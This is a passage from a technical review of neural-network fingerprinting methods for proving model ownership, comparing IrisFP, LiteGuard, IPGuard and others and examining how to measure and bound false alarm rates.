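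*NaturalFinger* (Yang and Lai, 2023) searches for realistic pictures that copies and unrelated models label differently. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network turns random numbers into pictures and another judges whether they look real. The search adjusts the random numbers until eight sample copies give the picture one label and eight sample unrelated models give it another. One result is a green bird that copies label "bird" and unrelated models label "frog". A detector for suspicious queries flagged 0.3% of these pictures, compared with 85% of IPGuard's and all of MetaFinger's.

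On a benchmark of 154 networks, NaturalFinger scored 0.91 on the measure that Cao and colleagues used to choose IPGuard's margin, and the next best method scored 0.78. However, the benchmark makes false matches somewhat easy to avoid, because Yang and Lai trained the copies on one half of the training pictures and the unrelated models on the other half. Real rivals may share a dataset.

### IrisFP: choosing groups of inputs

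IrisFP uses its pools only to choose among finished inputs. The owner starts with the inputs described earlier, near the point where the regions of all the labels meet, then makes slightly altered versions of each and steers each version towards its own randomly chosen label. Five of these versions form one composite fingerprint. They look almost identical, so an unrelated network will tend to give all five the same label and match few of the recorded labels.

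The owner next measures what share of the five labels each sample model returns, and computes the mean and standard deviation of this share in each pool. *IrisFP* ranks the composites by Cohen's d, which divides the gap between the two means by the typical spread:

d = (copy mean − unrelated mean) / √[(copy spread² + unrelated spread²) / 2].

Suppose copies return 0.90 of composite A's labels on average and unrelated models return 0.30, with a spread of 0.10 in both pools. For composite B, copies average 1.00 with a spread of 0.10, and unrelated models average 0.20 with a spread of 0.30. B has the larger gap between means, 0.80 against 0.60, but d is 6.0 for A and only 3.6 for B, because unrelated models vary so much on B that some may come close to matching it.

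Each composite also gets its own threshold, an average of the two means in which the mean with the smaller spread counts for more:

threshold = (copy mean / copy spread + unrelated mean / unrelated spread) / (1 / copy spread + 1 / unrelated spread).

This gives 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B. Each threshold is the same number of standard deviations from both means, three for A and two for B. A suspect model matches A if it returns at least three of the five labels, and B if it returns at least four. If either spread is zero, the threshold is the midpoint between the means. The owner declares the suspect model derived if it matches enough of the composites. A cut-off of 45% to 50% worked best.

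In the experiments, each pool had nine models. The copies were made by fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training, and the unrelated models had three different designs. The test used 120 other copies and 120 other unrelated models. Half of these copies were made by methods that the pool lacked, namely pruning, pruning followed by fine-tuning, and noise followed by fine-tuning. Half of the unrelated models had designs that the pool lacked. With 40 composites, or 200 pictures, the AUC for a ResNet-18 ranged from 0.854 to 0.940 across five datasets. IPGuard's ranged from 0.471 to 0.726, and the best of the other three competing methods scored between 0.799 and 0.845.

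Removing parts of the method shows where the improvement comes from. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single inputs near the meeting point | 0.691 |
| The best of those inputs | 0.748 |
| The best composites, one threshold for all | 0.812 |
| The best composites, a threshold for each | 0.893 |

The single inputs scored about the same as IPGuard's 0.675, so placing inputs where all the regions meet seems to achieve little by itself. Most of the gain comes from grouping the inputs and using the pools to select them and set their thresholds.

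### LiteGuard: fewer models to train

LiteGuard aims to reduce the computation the pools require. It builds on MetaV, a 2022 method that trains all its fingerprint inputs together with one small neural network, the verifier. The verifier takes the suspect model's outputs for all the inputs at once and returns a probability that the model is a copy. Neither method compares labels with recorded ones, so both also work on models that predict a number or generate data. But the verifier uses the full list of outputs, so it gets much less information from a product that returns only a label.

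MetaV needs many sample models because it adjusts many numbers at once. A CIFAR-100 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so 100 inputs have 307,200, and the verifier has weights to adjust too. With few sample models, the search can find a combination that fits those models and no others. In *LiteGuard*, Yang and colleagues give every input its own verifier, which multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. They train each input and its verifier separately from the rest, so the search adjusts only 3,172 numbers at a time. The final score is the average over all verifiers.

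The loss for each pair is

0.5 × (error on the base model) + 1.0 × (error on a random copy) + 1.5 × (error on a random unrelated model),

so copies and unrelated models have equal weight overall. For more variety in the pools, Yang and colleagues use checkpoints, snapshots of a network that developers save during training. On CIFAR-100 they took one snapshot every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) from epoch 400 to epoch 600. Earlier snapshots answer almost at random, and the very last ones are nearly identical to the finished network.

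In the version that needs the least training, the copy pool held only the base model and its snapshots, and the other pool held one unrelated model and its snapshots, so the owner had to train only one extra network. On CIFAR-100, this version had an AUC of 0.936 on 91 copies and 100 unrelated models, compared with 0.676 for MetaV under the same restriction and 0.708 for IPGuard. On four other tasks, such as predicting properties of molecules, its AUC ranged from 0.803 to 0.977. On the molecule task, LiteGuard scored 0.858 with two trained models per pool, slightly more than MetaV with ten, and 0.944 with five, close to MetaV with thirty.

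The separate verifiers and the snapshots seem to matter about equally. Giving MetaV separate verifiers raised its CIFAR-100 score from 0.676 to 0.793, and giving LiteGuard a single shared verifier lowered its score from 0.936 to 0.809. When groups of inputs shared a verifier, the AUC fell steadily as the groups got larger, to 0.853 for groups of 50.

In this version, LiteGuard's copy pool contained no modified networks, yet the AUC was 0.955 on pruned CIFAR-100 copies and 0.975 on copies that were both pruned and fine-tuned. Distilled copies were harder to identify, with an AUC of 0.786. When the task was predicting protein properties, their AUC was 0.534, barely better than chance.

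### Do the choices hold for new models?

All these methods depend on inputs that separate the sample models also separating models outside the sample. The inputs that Lukas and colleagues generated had nearly perfect conferrability on the pools, but at a pixel limit of 0.01 they averaged only 0.49 on five new copies and five new unrelated models. The new copies matched on 85% of the inputs and the new unrelated models on 42%. Allowing larger changes to the original picture, with a limit of 0.15, raised these rates to 98% and 75%.

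Bad luck in choosing the sample can't explain this. If an input really matched 42% of unrelated models, the chance that it would match none of 18 randomly chosen ones is 0.58 to the power 18, or about 1 in 18,000. The pool models were not a fair test, because the search had used their gradients to shape the inputs. It had partly learned the peculiarities of those 18 networks instead of what unrelated networks have in common. Lukas and colleagues expect larger pools to help. (The remaining false matches also give a dishonest accuser something to exploit.)

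IrisFP avoids some of this problem because it creates its inputs without the pools and uses the pools only to select among them. Selection can still favour inputs that do well on the sampled models by chance, but it can't tailor the inputs to those models. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.792 with one model per pool, 0.916 with nine and 0.918 with twelve, with most of the gain reached by six models per pool. Yang and colleagues likewise report that varying the pool size between two and ten has little effect on AnaFP, which uses its pools only to estimate its bounds.

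Having the right kind of copy in the pool isn't always enough. *IrisFP* included adversarially trained copies in its pool, but its AUC on new ones was 0.929 on CIFAR-10 and 0.545 on Tiny-ImageNet. A fingerprint can also survive a change that the pool lacks. ADV-TRA, an older method that uses no pools, already separated pruned copies from unrelated models perfectly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so good pruning results on those datasets are weak evidence that the pools help. For a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, IrisFP's AUC on pruned copies was 0.829, against 0.765 for the best rival.

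Tests by other researchers are a better check, since they use new networks and settings. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022) tested conferrable examples on CIFAR-10 networks of four designs. On copies trained from the base model's answers, the AUC was 0.83 if the copier saw only labels and 0.90 if the copier saw probabilities, compared with 1.0 in the original experiment. IPGuard scored 0.81 on both, so it trailed conferrable examples by much less than in the original experiment. On pruned copies, conferrable examples scored 0.95 and IPGuard 1.00, possibly because the pools lacked pruned networks. The weakness didn't appear on Tiny-ImageNet, where conferrable examples scored 1.00 on all of these copies.

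The closest thing to an outside test of LiteGuard comes from largely the same group. In *UniReFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it on three other image collections. For classifiers, it was perfect on copies that had been fine-tuned, pruned or both, but its AUC on distilled copies was 0.598, 0.785 and 0.705. For networks that outline the objects in a picture, its AUC was 0.951, 0.978 and 0.690 on pruned copies, and 0.636, 0.911 and 0.285 on distilled copies. An AUC of 0.285 means the copies usually scored lower than the unrelated models, which is much worse than chance. The method therefore generalises well to copies that keep most of the base model's weights, but unreliably to copies that keep none.

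An owner can at least fill the pool with the unrelated models most likely to match the fingerprint by mistake. Lukas and colleagues found that unrelated models trained on the base model's own dataset matched significantly more often than those trained on CINIC. A pool of models trained on the owner's data should therefore overstate the risk of false matches with rivals' models trained on different data, which is safer than understating it.

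### What the pools cost

The number of full training runs varies widely between methods. Conferrable examples took 36, because the sample copies are also trained from scratch. IrisFP needs at least 12, for nine unrelated models and three distilled copies, while MetaFinger did well with six and LiteGuard with one. IPGuard and the characteristic examples need none to generate a fingerprint. For a network that cost as much to train as GPT-3, 36 more such runs would cost about 166 million dollars, and even LiteGuard's single run would double the training cost. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that conferrable examples may be impractical when training even one model is prohibitively expensive.

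Guan and colleagues timed three methods on CIFAR-10. Conferrable examples took 7.1 hours, IPGuard took under 8 minutes, and their own method took 4.5 seconds. Their method pastes patches of one photograph into another, then checks whether the similarities among the suspect model's outputs for these pictures match those among the base model's outputs. It uses no pools, yet its AUC was 1.00 on pruned copies and on distilled copies, which are trained from the base model's answers.

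*IrisFP* reports that its own method takes 62 minutes on a ResNet-18 and IPGuard takes 59 seconds. The 62 minutes probably leave out most of the pool training, because training nine unrelated models for 600 epochs each takes 5,400 passes through 50,000 pictures, which would allow only 0.7 seconds per pass. An owner can avoid some of this work by downloading public models for the unrelated pool, as *IrisFP* suggests, if the task is common enough for such models to exist. Pruned and fine-tuned copies take little computation to make, and snapshots take no extra computation if the owner kept them.

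A method without pools also saves less than these figures suggest, because the owner still needs some unrelated models for testing. An owner who used pools needs a second set for the tests, because testing on the models that shaped the fingerprint would make false matches look much rarer than they are.

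## Measuring uniqueness and controlling false alarms

Before accusing anyone, an owner needs to know the test's false alarm rate, which is how often it flags a model unrelated to the base model. Most papers instead report a score for how well the fingerprint separates copies from unrelated models. These scores help to compare fingerprints, but they don't measure the false alarm rate, and most experiments include too few unrelated models to show that the rate is below a few per cent.

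### The Uniqueness Score

The Uniqueness Score of Wang and colleagues is the percentage of inputs on which a pruned copy matches minus the percentage on which an unrelated model matches. With the filter and a δ of 0.001, the copy of VGG-16 pruned at 40% matches on 89% of the inputs and the unrelated VGG-19 on 24%, so the score is 65. With the plain fingerprint, the copy pruned at 80% matches on 25% and VGG-19 on 47%, so the score is −22. In the second case, any threshold low enough to flag the copy (25% or less) also flags VGG-19, and a threshold between 26% and 47% flags only VGG-19.

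Wang and colleagues treat a negative score as a sign that the fingerprint is prone to false claims, but a positive score isn't enough to set the threshold. Suppose a copy matches on 100% of one fingerprint's inputs and an unrelated model matches on 35%, while for a second fingerprint the rates are 65% and 0%. Both fingerprints score 65. A threshold of 70% would work for the first fingerprint, but for the second it would miss the copy. A threshold of 30% would catch that copy, but for the first fingerprint it would falsely flag the unrelated model.

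An average score can also hide a false alarm. In the best CIFAR-10 result, the twenty unrelated networks have an average match rate of 51%. The average would be the same if nineteen of them matched on 48 or 49 inputs and the last one matched on 98, more than the 94 matches for the most heavily pruned copy.

Ratios of scores are even less meaningful. Wang and colleagues claim a score four times that of the plain fingerprint. At 40% pruning the scores are 65 and 13, a ratio of five. At 80% pruning they are 32 and −22, and the ratio is meaningless because one score is negative.

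### AUC and F1

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of derived models that the test detects against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the share of all pairs of a derived model and an unrelated model in which the derived model matches on more inputs, counting a tie as half. The five pruned copies of VGG-16 match on 60, 60, 60, 42 and 25 of the plain inputs. Three of these counts exceed VGG-19's 47, so the AUC against VGG-19 alone is 3/5, or 0.6.

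The F1-score describes a single threshold:

F1 = 2 × copies detected / (2 × copies detected + false alarms + copies missed).

A fingerprint test's F1 score depends on the mix of copies and unrelated models in the experiment. Suppose a test detects all of 10 copies and flags 10% of unrelated models. Its F1 is 0.95 if the experiment includes 10 unrelated models and 0.17 if it includes 1,000.

Wang and colleagues computed both measures for five pruned copies, one at each pruning ratio, and seven unrelated ImageNet networks: VGG-19, three ResNets and three DenseNets. The table lists their results alongside the lowest Uniqueness Score that each fingerprint reached against VGG-19 at any of the five pruning ratios.

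| Version | δ | AUC | F1 | Lowest Uniqueness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0.87 | 0.91 | −22 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.003 | 0.96 | 0.91 | −3 |
| Noise | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Noise | 0.007 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Noise, averaged | 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −7 |
| Noise, averaged | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.95 | unreliable |
| Noise, averaged | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 15 |
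| Noise, averaged | 0.007 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Filter and noise | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Filter and noise | 0.003 | 1 | 1 | 23 |
| Filter and noise | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Filter and noise | 0.007 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All four filtered fingerprints have a perfect AUC, so Wang and colleagues conclude that they cause no false alarms at an appropriate threshold. But the AUC doesn't measure the size of the gap between the match rates of copies and unrelated models. With a δ of 0.007, VGG-19 matches on 98 of the 100 inputs and the copies match on all of them, so only a threshold of 0.99 or 1.00 works, and a new set of inputs could easily erase the difference.

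Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. With averaging and a δ of 0.005, every pruned copy matched on all 100 inputs, and VGG-19 matched on 85. The AUC could then be below 1 only if one of the ResNets or DenseNets also matched on all 100, but Wang and colleagues expected those networks to match less often than VGG-19. An F1 of 0.95 is also impossible with five copies and one threshold, because a single mistake lowers it to 0.91 or less. The published numbers may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't explain this.

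### ARUC: measuring the gap

Cao and colleagues rejected the AUC as insufficient for the same reason. The models in an experiment are only a sample of those an owner might meet, and a wide gap in matching rates makes it more likely that one threshold will also work for the others. They therefore proposed the area under the robustness-uniqueness curves, or ARUC. Let R(t) be the share of derived models that the test detects at threshold t, and U(t) the share of unrelated models that it clears. Then

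ARUC = the integral from 0 to 1 of min{R(t), U(t)} dt.

For the filtered VGG-16 fingerprint with a δ of 0.001, the copies match on 89, 89, 89, 82 and 56 inputs, and VGG-19, the only unrelated model considered, matches on 24.

- Up to a threshold of 0.24, the test flags VGG-19, so U is 0 and this stretch adds nothing.
- From 0.24 to 0.56, every answer is correct, which adds 0.32 × 1 = 0.32.
- From 0.56 to 0.82, the test detects four of the five copies, which adds 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.21.
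- From 0.82 to 0.89, it detects three, which adds 0.07 × 0.6 = 0.04.

The ARUC is 0.57. For a δ of 0.007, only the stretch from 0.98 to 1 counts, and the ARUC is 0.02.

In Cao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the iterative gradient sign method also separated all copies from all unrelated models. But the lowest matching rate among copies was 0.09 and the highest among unrelated models was 0.03, so its ARUC was only 0.59, compared with 0.94 for IPGuard.

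The ARUC has weaknesses too. It gives the plain VGG-16 fingerprint 0.13 × 0.6 = 0.08, four times the score of the filtered fingerprint with a δ of 0.007, even though no threshold on the plain fingerprint separates copies of VGG-16 from VGG-19 without error. The ARUC also has no fixed chance level. Random-pixel inputs scored 0.22 on ImageNet, 0.35 on CIFAR-10 and 0.52 on CIFAR-100. The formula also weights missed copies and false accusations equally.

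Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, instead report the share of copies detected when the false alarm rate is at most 5%, because false alarms are harmful. This measure can give a very different impression of a test than its AUC does. Yang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.756 for AnaFP on distilled CIFAR-10 copies, but at a threshold that detected 80% of those copies, AnaFP also flagged 22% of the unrelated models. An experiment with seven unrelated models can't measure a 5% rate, since one false alarm would make the rate 14%.

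### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a test flags none of N unrelated models. If its true false alarm rate is p, and the models are independent draws, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the usual 95% upper bound on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

| Unrelated models, none flagged | Upper bound on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 7, as in Wang and colleagues' ImageNet test | 35% |
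| 20 | 14% |
| 80, as in Cao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test | 3.7% |
| 120, the number in the AnaFP test | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even though Wang and colleagues found no false matches, their test could therefore still have a false-alarm rate of one in three. The bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance and for any threshold above the highest matching rate among the N models, but not if the owner also used those models to choose the fingerprint's settings.

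The bound also assumes that the N models are a random sample of the models the owner will test. Collections of public pretrained networks, often called model zoos, don't meet this assumption because they contain families of closely related designs, usually trained on the same data in similar ways. The seven ImageNet networks come from three families. If the members of a family always behaved alike, the effective N would be 3 and the bound would be 63%. The effective N is probably between 3 and 7.

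Cao and colleagues' 80 unrelated models consist of 50 networks with the base model's design, ten VGG16s, ten small LeNet-5 networks and ten random forests, which aren't neural networks. The random forests were about 40% accurate and the LeNet-5s about 65%, compared with 91% for the base model. No competitor would sell models this inaccurate, so the fingerprint's failure to match them is little evidence that it wouldn't match a good rival model. Without these 20 models, N is 60 and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 4.9%.

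Reusing models inflates N even more. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports no false alarms in 144 tests of its own method, which would give a bound of 2.1%. The tests used four base models with twelve models derived from each, and for every base model, the 36 derived from the other three served as the unrelated group. Counting 36 models instead of 144 tests gives a bound of 8%, and even that treats the 36 as independent, although they derive from only three base models.

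*The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which fingerprints language models, interprets such counts more carefully. It reports no false positives for any of three base models but doesn't treat the rate as zero. It also doesn't pool the results into 0 out of 300, because the three models may have different rates. If each model supplied 100 responses, the upper bound would be 3% for a single model and 1% for the pooled results.

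Even a well-chosen sample of unrelated models may underestimate the false alarm rate, because owners don't pick suspects at random. They test products that resemble their own, and a network that behaves similarly on ordinary pictures may also match more of the fingerprint.

### Why 100 inputs are not 100 independent witnesses

The matching rate also has a sampling error. If a suspect model would match on a share p of all the inputs the owner's method could generate, its rate on n of them has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 inputs and a p of 0.5, this is 5 percentage points. The best VGG-16 fingerprint has rates of 56% for the most heavily pruned copy and 24% for VGG-19. Two standard deviations either way give ranges of about 46% to 66% and 15% to 33%, which don't overlap. Using 400 inputs instead of 100 would halve the standard deviation.

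Testing a suspect model on more inputs measures its match rate more precisely, but it doesn't show how much unrelated models differ from one another, which can be the larger source of error. With the fast gradient sign method, Cao and colleagues' fifty networks of the same design matched on between 6 and 66 of the 100 inputs, a range of 60 percentage points. If all fifty had the same underlying match rate, chance would typically produce a range of about 22 points.

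Ignoring these differences can make a match look much more convincing than it is. Suppose unrelated models match on 10% of the inputs on average, and the owner treats each input as an independent trial with a 10% chance of a match. Thirty or more matches in 100 would then happen about once in 40 million tests. But the average would also be about 10% if one unrelated model in twenty matched on half the inputs and the others matched on 8%. The false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.30 would then be about 5%.

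The inputs behave alike because they come from the same base model and the same search. If an unrelated network has learned the textures that the search relies on, it will match many inputs at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Uniqueness of Neural Networks Fingerprints with Informative Triggers*, address this redundancy when tracing a network among many candidates. They add inputs one at a time, choosing the one that contributes the most information beyond those already chosen.

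### Attempts at a guarantee

Godinot and colleagues note that fingerprints, unlike watermarks, lack a theoretical guarantee on false alarms. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) gives an example of such a guarantee for a watermark. The owner has 50 secret inputs generated from a key. With ten possible labels, a model without the watermark should match on each input with probability 1/10, so it should reach at least 11 matches by chance in 0.935% of tests. In 36,000 tests on each dataset, the measured rate was 0.925% for MNIST and 0.966% for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

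The same calculation fails for characteristic examples, even though Wang and colleagues also pick their labels at random. For 100 CIFAR-10 inputs, it gives a chance below 0.1% that an unrelated network will match on 21 or more, but unrelated networks matched on an average of 68 plain inputs.

*FIT-Print* states a false-alarm bound for a classifier fingerprint. The owner chooses a pattern of 256 bits, such as a tiny logo, and adjusts a set of images until numbers computed from the base model's outputs on them reproduce the pattern. A suspect model counts as derived if fewer than 31.6% of its bits are wrong. If every bit of an unrelated model were a fair coin flip, 128 would be wrong on average, and the chance of 80 or fewer being wrong would be below one in a billion.

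The coin-flip assumption does not hold when the suspect model returns only labels. In Shao and colleagues' measurements, unrelated models then got an average of 36.9% of the bits wrong in one version of the method and 39.9% in the other, not 50%. If each bit were independently wrong with a probability of 0.369, the false alarm rate at the same threshold would be about 3.5%. At 0.399, it would be about 0.3%. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore does not apply to this setting, although they observed no false alarms here either.

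Godinot and colleagues prove a bound for a much simpler test. The owner takes a random picture that the base model labels wrongly and flags the suspect model if it gives the same wrong label. Let a be the base model's accuracy, b the suspect's accuracy and D the share of pictures on which the two disagree. The probability that the test clears the suspect is at least

(D − (1 − b)) / (1 − a).

If both models are 90% accurate and disagree on 15% of pictures, the bound is (0.15 − 0.10)/0.10, or one half. If they disagree on 10% or less, the bound is zero and gives no guarantee. A majority vote over many pictures helps only when the bound is above one half. The owner also has to measure D on the suspect model. The proof applies to models that differ, whatever their origin, so a heavily pruned copy that disagrees on 15% of pictures gets the same protection as an unrelated model.

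### Fixing the threshold before the test

Without a reliable formula, an owner has to set the threshold by testing unrelated models. None of these models should have been used to make the fingerprint, and some should share the base model's design and training data. The owner freezes the inputs, chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, measures the matching rates and only then sets the threshold.

An owner can limit the chance of a false alarm by ranking unrelated models by their matching rates. Suppose the owner tests N unrelated models and sets the threshold just above the highest rate. If the next unrelated model is drawn in the same way, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 models. The chance that it ranks first and causes a false alarm is therefore at most 1/(N + 1), or 1% with 99 models. With the same 99 models, an owner who accepts 5% can set the threshold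 just above the fifth-highest rate. This limit doesn't depend on independent inputs or on matching rates following a bell curve, but the suspect must resemble the test models.

The highest matching rate among Cao and colleagues' fifty same-design CIFAR-10 networks was 0.09. A threshold of 0.10 would give a false alarm probability of at most 1/51, or about 2%, for another network of this kind. The lowest rate among the pruned copies was 0.71, so the owner can set a much higher threshold, such as 0.50. This should reduce false alarms, though fifty models are too few to measure by how much. A wide gap between unrelated models and pruned copies is valuable because it lets the owner raise the threshold in this way. The filtered VGG-16 fingerprint at a δ of 0.007 would leave no room to do so.

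*IrisFP* sets its thresholds between the average match rates for copies and for unrelated models, so it doesn't fix the false alarm rate at a chosen level. A threshold two standard deviations above the average for unrelated models gives a false alarm rate of about 2% if their match rates follow a bell curve, and possibly much more if a few of them match unusually often.

A threshold that worked in one experiment may fail in another. When Shao and colleagues tested IPGuard on classifiers of flowers and dog breeds, it flagged 30.6% of the unrelated models, although it had raised no false alarms on CIFAR-10. An owner should therefore repeat the calibration for each new base model, and record the inputs and the threshold before querying any suspect model.

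### Screening many suspects when theft is rare

A false alarm rate that is acceptable for testing one suspect model may be too high for searching an app store. If an owner tests 200 unrelated models at a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%, assuming the errors are independent. To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per model must be about 0.025%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, the owner would have to test about 12,000 unrelated models without a false alarm.

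Retesting each flagged model with fresh inputs helps only against false matches that arose by chance from the first set of inputs. An unrelated model that matched because it learned similar features will probably match again.

The probability that a match is correct also depends on how common copying is among the models tested. For distilled copies, AnaFP has an 80% detection rate and a 22% false alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 suspect models were distilled copies, the test would flag 8 of them, but also about 218 of the 990 unrelated models. Only 8 of the 226 matches, or about 3.5%, would be correct. If other evidence had already made copying as likely as not, the same match would raise the probability from 50% to 78%.

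A stricter threshold would give a better ratio, but finding no false alarms in a small sample doesn't show that the rate is low enough. Suppose a test detects every copy and flags none of 80 unrelated models. Its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%, which would mean about 37 false alarms among the 990 unrelated models and only 10 correct matches. A match can tell an owner much more if there was already a reason for suspicion, such as a leaked file, a former employee or an unexplained similarity, than if the owner tests every product on the market.

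## How the methods compare, on pruning and on harder changes

The methods now hardly differ on pruning alone. In one test on CIFAR-10, seven fingerprints all identified pruned copies almost perfectly. Most did much worse when the copier also retrained the network, and all struggled with distilled copies. None of the comparisons below that cover these harder changes includes characteristic examples. Wang and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, frontier stitching and sensitive samples, which have different purposes.

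### Frontier stitching

Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, describe a way to mark a network by slightly moving its decision boundary around a few chosen pictures. The owner takes four steps:

1. Apply the fast gradient sign method to training pictures that the network labels correctly, which moves each picture towards the boundary in a single step.
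2. Keep equal numbers of "true adversaries", which the network now labels wrongly, and "false adversaries", which it still labels correctly.
3. Retrain the network until it labels all of these pictures correctly. The false adversaries hold the boundary in place while it moves around the true ones.
4. Send the pictures to a suspect network and count the wrong labels.

The threshold comes from assuming that an unmarked network labels each picture correctly with probability one half. With 100 pictures, the owner declares a match if the suspect makes fewer than 42 errors. Under that assumption, an unmarked network would make so few errors in about 4% of tests.

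Frontier stitching is a watermark rather than a fingerprint because the owner retrains the network. The recorded labels are the correct ones, so an unrelated network matches on every picture it labels correctly. If it labels all 50 false adversaries correctly, it only has to label 9 of the 50 true ones correctly to cause a false alarm. The mark is therefore distinctive only if adversarial examples transfer to unrelated networks, which Le Merrer and colleagues expected but fingerprint makers try to avoid.

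They also noticed that a fingerprint's need to survive changes to the model conflicts with its need to be unique. Strictly speaking, a slightly modified copy is a different network, so no set of inputs can match every modified copy and reject every other network. They handled this by counting mismatches and tolerating some.

In *Characteristic Examples*, Wang and colleagues used their own plain characteristic examples instead of running frontier stitching because they considered the two methods similar. But unlike frontier stitching, plain characteristic examples start from random pixels, go deep into a label's region over 500 steps and leave the network unchanged. The fourfold improvement in Uniqueness Score that the paper reports is therefore over its own simplest version.

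*Intrinsic Examples* includes a table of CIFAR-10 results for frontier stitching, which gives the percentage of inputs on which pruned copies matched at each of three step sizes.

| Weights removed | Step 0.025 | Step 0.05 | Step 0.1 | Plain version of *Intrinsic Examples* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, scattered | 18 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 98 |
| 95%, scattered | 16 | 21.5 | 27.5 | 64 |
| 70%, by column | 4.5 | 7 | 13 | 38 |
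| 90%, by pattern | 11.5 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 83 |

The gap is large, but Wang and colleagues probably left out the stitching, since they describe the method as needing no retraining and list the same base model, with the same accuracy, for every method. If they did leave it out, these figures are for ordinary adversarial examples made in one step and don't show how well a stitched network would keep its mark.

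### Sensitive samples

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) addresses a different problem, checking whether a cloud service is still running exactly the network a customer uploaded. Someone may have planted a hidden fault in the network, or the provider may have replaced it with a smaller version to save money. The paper's example is a compressed VGG-16 that takes up a forty-ninth of the space and loses only 0.33% in accuracy, so ordinary test pictures would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

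The customer needs pictures for which the network's outputs change as much as possible when the weights change. Suppose an output is a weight multiplied by an input value. Changing the weight by 0.01 moves the output by 0.01 if the input is 1, and by 0.1 if the input is 10, so the larger input makes the change easier to detect. For a real network, the customer starts from an ordinary picture and alters it in small steps that make the outputs more sensitive to the weights. The customer keeps the picture close to the original so that the provider can't recognise it as a test.

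The customer then chooses a few of these pictures that together activate as many of the network's neurons as possible, because changing a weight attached to an inactive neuron doesn't affect the output. The customer records the original network's outputs for these pictures and compares them with the outputs from the cloud. In tests by He and colleagues, this method detected more than 99% of altered networks with fewer than ten queries.

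In *Characteristic Examples*, Wang and colleagues tested eight sensitive samples on pruned networks and reported a matching rate of 0.04%. They call it unreasonable to treat pruning as illegitimate. But He and colleagues, who developed sensitive samples, count compression by the provider as an attack, so a low matching rate means that their method worked. The figure is also puzzling because 0.04% is about one match in 2,500 answers, and the 25 pruned copies of VGG-16 would give only 200 answers to one set of eight samples.

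### Detecting tampering requires fragile inputs

*Intrinsic Examples* includes a test that shows how robustness makes tampering harder to detect. A fault injection attack changes a few weights so that the network mislabels chosen pictures but treats the rest as before. Wang and colleagues made ten such networks by altering the last layer, targeting between one and ten pictures out of 1,000 in each. Each network stayed within five percentage points of its original accuracy.

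The noise that helps an input keep matching after pruning also helps it keep matching after sabotage. The inputs made with worst-case noise had a 100% matching rate on all ten networks, so they missed every attack. The matching rate of the random-noise inputs fell slightly as the number of faults grew. The plain inputs reacted most, with their rate falling to 88% after a single fault.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a client should use all three kinds of input and suspect fault injection if only the plain ones score low. But legitimate pruning can produce the same result. In the pruning tests described earlier, removing 90% of the weights in a scattered pattern also lowered only the plain inputs' rate, again to 88%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the client would have to ask the engineers how they had compressed the network.

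Later work on detecting tampering uses even more fragile inputs. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* requires inputs that react to any alteration. In *SDBF*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) place their inputs near steep parts of the decision boundary, where a small change to the network is most likely to change the label. On ImageNet, a single input of this kind, placed near a point where ten labels meet, detected pruning 95.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a sensitive sample. It detected a replacement network with a different architecture 96.1% of the time. Such an input is useless for proving ownership, because a pruned copy and an unrelated network fail the test about equally often.

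### Why results from separate papers don't give a ranking

IPGuard and conferrable examples would have been fairer comparisons, since both aim to prove ownership. Wang and colleagues' *Characteristic Examples* cites conferrable examples but doesn't test them, and it neither cites nor tests IPGuard. Yang and colleagues' AnaFP paper cites characteristic examples but leaves them out of its comparison.

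The same method can score very differently in two experiments, so comparing published scores doesn't fill this gap. On fine-tuned copies of CIFAR-10 models, IPGuard had an AUC of 1.00 when Guan and colleagues tested it and 0.741 when Yang and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each copy for up to 200 passes through the data, which may have moved the decision boundaries further. They also used unrelated models of ten architectures, while Guan and colleagues used four.

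"Pruning" also covers several different procedures. For IPGuard, Cao and colleagues removed up to 40% of individual weights, or up to seven sixteenths of the filters. Wang and colleagues removed up to 95% of individual weights, and the pruned copies lost less than one point of accuracy, which suggests the team retrained them. Yang and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% without retraining. Guan and colleagues removed whole neurons that were rarely active. A fingerprint that survives one of these procedures could fail under another.

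The choice of unrelated models matters just as much. Wang and colleagues tested characteristic examples against twenty unrelated CIFAR-10 networks with the base model's architecture, which are probably harder to reject than networks of other designs. They also report mainly Uniqueness Scores, which are average gaps in matching rates and can't be converted into an AUC without the rate for each network.

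### Seven methods on the same networks

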